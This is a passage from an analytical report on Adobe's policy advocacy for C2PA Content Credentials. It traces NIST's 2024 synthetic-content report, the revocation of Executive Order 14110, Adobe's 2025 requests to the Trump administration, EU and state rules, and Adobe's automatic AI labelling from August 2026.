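The main public result of section 4.5 was NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, and Adobe had two chances to influence it. When NIST invited comments on its tasks under the order, Adobe replied on 2 February 2024, according to NIST's list of responses. NIST published a draft of the report on 29 April and took comments until 2 June. C2PA commented on 31 May and Adobe on 2 June.

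Nearly 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft. They included Intel and Truepic, which had co-founded C2PA with Adobe, and BSA, the trade association whose board Rao sat on. Digimarc and the Electronic Privacy Information Center also commented. NIST's list shows who commented and when, but not what Adobe asked for, so it doesn't show whether Adobe influenced the final text.

Clause (a) called for a report from the Secretary of Commerce to OMB and the national security adviser. NIST's draft was a separate document meant to inform that report, according to NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023). It is unclear when the Secretary sent the report, or whether it differed much from NIST's document.

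NIST released the final version on 20 November 2024. It did not give Adobe the official recommendation that would have helped the company most. Under a disclaimer at the front, naming a company or product does not imply endorsement by any government agency. NIST described C2PA's specification more fully than the other metadata formats. It called the specification freely available and noted that C2PA wanted to make it an international standard through the International Organization for Standardization, but much of the description concerned what was missing.

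One gap was independent testing, since C2PA had mostly evaluated the system itself by working through how people might misuse it or come to harm. NIST suggested further analysis, including red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also noted some outside experts' concerns about security and complexity. One of the critiques it linked to came from the developers of SEAL, a competing way of signing files, who had an interest in finding fault. But the 2026 security study by Golaszewski and colleagues was the kind of analysis NIST had suggested, and it found serious problems.

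Another gap was that C2PA's specification, when NIST wrote, allowed lost records to be recovered from storage using a fingerprint or watermark but did not specify which methods to use for either. Adobe could build a working system without an agreed method because it had its own watermark, but other companies' software might not be able to read that watermark.

The privacy concerns NIST raised complicate Adobe's main request to Congress, which is that platforms keep provenance metadata attached. Many platforms remove at least some metadata to protect their users, since it can reveal when, where and by whom a picture was taken. NIST described this as a trade-off between transparency and privacy. A law against removing metadata would therefore need to let users delete sensitive details. NIST did not say whether Congress should pass such a law, because its report dealt with technology and largely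 left regulation aside.

### The deadlines and the revocation

NIST published its final version 147 days after 26 June 2024, the deadline for the clause (a) report. If that report was late, the deadlines that followed would have moved back too. The table compares the original calendar with one that assumes the Secretary of Commerce submitted the clause (a) report on the day NIST published its own.

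| Step | Latest date if every step was on time | Latest date counting from 20 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce report, clause (a) | 26 June 2024 | 20 November 2024 |
| Commerce guidance, clause (b) | 23 December 2024 | 19 May 2025 |
| OMB guidance, clause (c) | 21 June 2025 | 15 November 2025 |

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce guidance had been due four weeks earlier under the original calendar, but under the later one Commerce still had about four months to write it. OMB's guidance was not yet due under either calendar.

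It is unclear whether Commerce ever issued guidance under clause (b). On a status page about its work under the order, NIST (2025) called the November document its "first synthetic content guidance report", which could suggest that the document also served as that guidance. However, NIST describes it in the text as an overview of technical approaches, and its subject matter follows clause (a) almost word for word. The word "first" also suggests that NIST expected to write more.

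There is no clear sign that OMB issued guidance under clause (c) either. Three days after the revocation, Trump told OMB to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. He did not name any guidance on labelling official content, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because he may have seen no need to revise it. The revocation ended both OMB's task and the purchasing council's, which depended on the guidance.

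The order that revoked Executive Order 14110 lists it in one line, as item (ggg), among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to federal pay (Federal Register, 2025). The opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI or content labelling. Another clause directed two White House officials to review what agencies had done under all the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

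In an order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump justified abandoning Biden's AI policy by describing certain existing policies as barriers to American innovation. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

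The revocation therefore ended the unfinished tasks but did not automatically cancel published work. NIST's report had little to suspend because it placed no duties on anyone. At the end of January, the NSA and its partner agencies published their information sheet on Content Credentials, which still referred readers to the NIST report for a fuller overview. The agencies may have finished writing the sheet before Trump took office, so the reference shows only that the report remained in use, not that the new administration supported it.

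No public response by Adobe to the revocation has come to light, so it is unclear whether the company welcomed it or objected in private. Adobe had no permanent legal chief at the time. Rao had announced in September 2024, before the presidential election, that he was stepping down, saying he wanted a break to spend more time with his family. He left late that year, according to The Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*. Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, ran the legal department until Louise Pentland arrived from the streaming company Roku in May 2025. Pentland also took charge of government relations.

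### Adobe's requests to the Trump administration

Trump's January order required an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments, and Adobe sent recommendations. In July 2025, Adobe published its views in *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth*, the week the plan was due.

In the article, Adobe asked government to require platforms to preserve any Content Credentials attached to the material they receive. It also asked government bodies to use Content Credentials themselves, so that citizens could check whether an announcement came from the agency or policymaker named on it. The second request had a similar purpose to clause (c), although Adobe did not mention the revoked order.

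| Subject | What Adobe wanted in 2023 | What Adobe wanted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | A duty to preserve provenance metadata and display it | A duty to preserve Content Credentials |
| Everyone who makes, uses or distributes content | Provenance requirements in AI legislation | No request |
| Government content | Provenance on material from Congress, and support for the order's plans for agencies | Use of Content Credentials by government bodies |
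| Election campaigns | Mandatory provenance in federal campaign material | No request |
| Imitation of artists' styles | A federal anti-impersonation right | The same right, and a separate law against AI copies of artists' voices and likenesses |

Adobe had narrowed its demands on others. It dropped Rao's proposed duty to display metadata, so a social network could have complied without showing the metadata to its users. It also left out the broad requirement for everyone who handles content, which would have been the hardest part to write into law. The request about campaigns may be missing simply because Parsons made it at a Senate meeting about elections, while the 2025 article was about economic growth.

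Adobe's request also became more specific. In 2023 it asked the Federal Election Commission for "Content Credentials, or similar provenance technology". Two years later it named only Content Credentials, so a platform could not have met the proposed duty by preserving another kind of record. Adobe said the duty would "help drive adoption of Content Credentials as an industry standard", which is direct evidence that it saw regulation as a way to spread the system it had helped to create.

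Adobe's justification changed more than its requests. In 2023, Parsons had warned senators about deepfakes, a word that the 2025 article does not use. The article instead presents the platform rule as a way to protect free speech by stopping both officials and businesses from becoming "arbiters of truth". It argues that a platform removes part of the creator's message when it deletes details such as who made a picture and how. If the platform keeps those details, readers can judge the picture for themselves, and nobody has to decide for them what is true.

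This argument is strongest for a photographer who deliberately attached a name to a picture and wants it kept. It is weaker for someone who attached details by accident or needs to remove them before posting, and Adobe did not say whether its proposed rule would let users remove them. Under the rule, the government would also be instructing private companies about what they publish. Adobe could answer that keeping a creator's own statement is less burdensome than judging whether a post is true, but platforms might still object.

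Adobe's argument from growth is less developed. It listed Content Credentials among policies that could "accelerate innovation", but did not explain how a duty to preserve metadata would make the economy grow, and gave no figures. It made a clearer economic case for its other proposals. Adobe argued that creators would have less reason to produce new work if people could freely use AI to imitate an artist's style. It also wanted governments to clarify how copyright law applies to the training of AI models.

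Adobe's general view of regulation had hardly changed. Like Rao in 2023, it wanted light rules for low-risk uses of AI and closer oversight of high-risk ones. Its example of a low-risk feature was an AI-powered font generator, which it would release as soon as its engineers could build it. It warned against "tightly regulating all AI models over a certain size". Executive Order 14110, which Adobe had praised as a whole in 2023, had drawn a similar line. Section 4.2 identified powerful models largely by the computing power used to train them, though it required reports and did not restrict the models.

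The new language and the timing suggest that Adobe adapted its case to an administration that disliked regulation and often spoke about free speech. This inference does not mean that Adobe was insincere, since a company can have several reasons for a policy and lead with the one its audience is most likely to accept. Adobe's proposed platform rule was still a request for regulation, which was not an obvious thing to ask of this administration.

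The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. According to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, the plan contained more than 90 federal policy actions and emphasised deregulation and infrastructure. It does not appear to have adopted either of Adobe's requests. Its deepfake proposals mainly addressed fake evidence in legal proceedings, so they focused more on detecting forgeries than on labelling content at its source.

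The next day, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a long page of praise for the plan, as Biden's White House had done for the order in 2023. The page does not quote Adobe. It does quote Arm, another founder of C2PA, and BSA, whose statement welcomes the plan's support for worker training, infrastructure and simpler government purchasing. Adobe's absence is weak evidence of its opinion, since it may have offered no statement or the White House may have left one out.

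### State and European rules

Adobe has also appealed to American state legislators. In slides hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, Adobe (2024) urged governments to adopt Content Credentials and raise public awareness of the risks of harmful synthetic content. It called C2PA an "opt-in technology" and said that disclosing a creator's identity should always be optional.

In Europe, Adobe has backed binding rules: the European Union AI Act's transparency requirements for companies whose tools generate content. In September 2024 Adobe signed the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges connected with the act. Adobe's *Report March 2025* (2025) describes this as "reiterating our support for the transparency requirements" in the act. Executive Order 14110 was still in force at the time, so Adobe's support for European labelling law was not a substitute for a lost American policy.

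Adobe has also been a signatory to the EU's code on disinformation since June 2022. The code became a formal Code of Conduct in January 2025, with optional commitments on provenance and the C2PA standard. In a later summary of its work under the code, Adobe welcomed those commitments and encouraged all relevant signatories to adopt them. By then, Adobe counted more than 5,500 members in the CAI.

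Pentland has kept to Rao's middle position on AI policy. In *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection*, a TechRadar interview mainly about copyright, she said that Adobe did not want to stifle innovation but that "we can't leave it completely unchecked".

### Automatic labels from August 2026

In August 2026, Adobe began automatically attaching C2PA metadata to material that people make or edit with its generative AI tools, and users can't turn this off. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a gradual introduction across four product groups: Creative Cloud (including Photoshop), Document Cloud (including Acrobat), Firefly, and Adobe's marketing software. The change covers images, video, audio, documents and text, though support varies between products.

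Firefly had attached Content Credentials since 2023, so the new policy had the most effect on programs where labelling had been optional. A photographer who fills in part of a sky with a generative tool now gets a record of the edit whether or not she wants one. Older AI-assisted features that do not generate content are exempt, and Adobe does not add labels to work finished before the change.

Adobe says on its customer help page that "new and emerging" transparency laws, including the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act, require providers of generative AI tools to attach durable, machine-readable metadata to qualifying content. It also says that these laws do not allow it to let customers turn the metadata off. This is Adobe's own reading of its duties, and it applies the policy to its products generally, not only for customers in California or Europe.

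These laws affect Adobe far more directly than section 4.5, which gave tasks only to federal officials. The duty Adobe now cites applies to makers of AI tools, including Adobe. It lets Adobe choose the technical format, and Adobe chose C2PA's.

The automatic record may include the application and AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole item or modified part of it. Adobe's list does not include the user's name, which partly meets the privacy concerns that WITNESS had raised. But the system is no longer entirely "opt-in technology", because users of Adobe's programs can no longer choose whether to create metadata for generative AI edits. NIST noted in 2024 that C2PA recommended creating metadata only after a user had actively agreed to it, and warned that nobody could enforce this recommendation.

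The labels are metadata, so they are invisible unless software displays them. Adobe does not automatically add a visible mark to the picture, and leaves customers to decide whether local laws require one. Its own programs are supposed to keep the labels when a file moves between them. If someone combines several AI-generated images, the new file gets its own label and, where the program supports it, keeps the history of each source image. Outside Adobe's programs, other companies decide whether to keep and display the labels, so a duty on platforms would still matter to Adobe.
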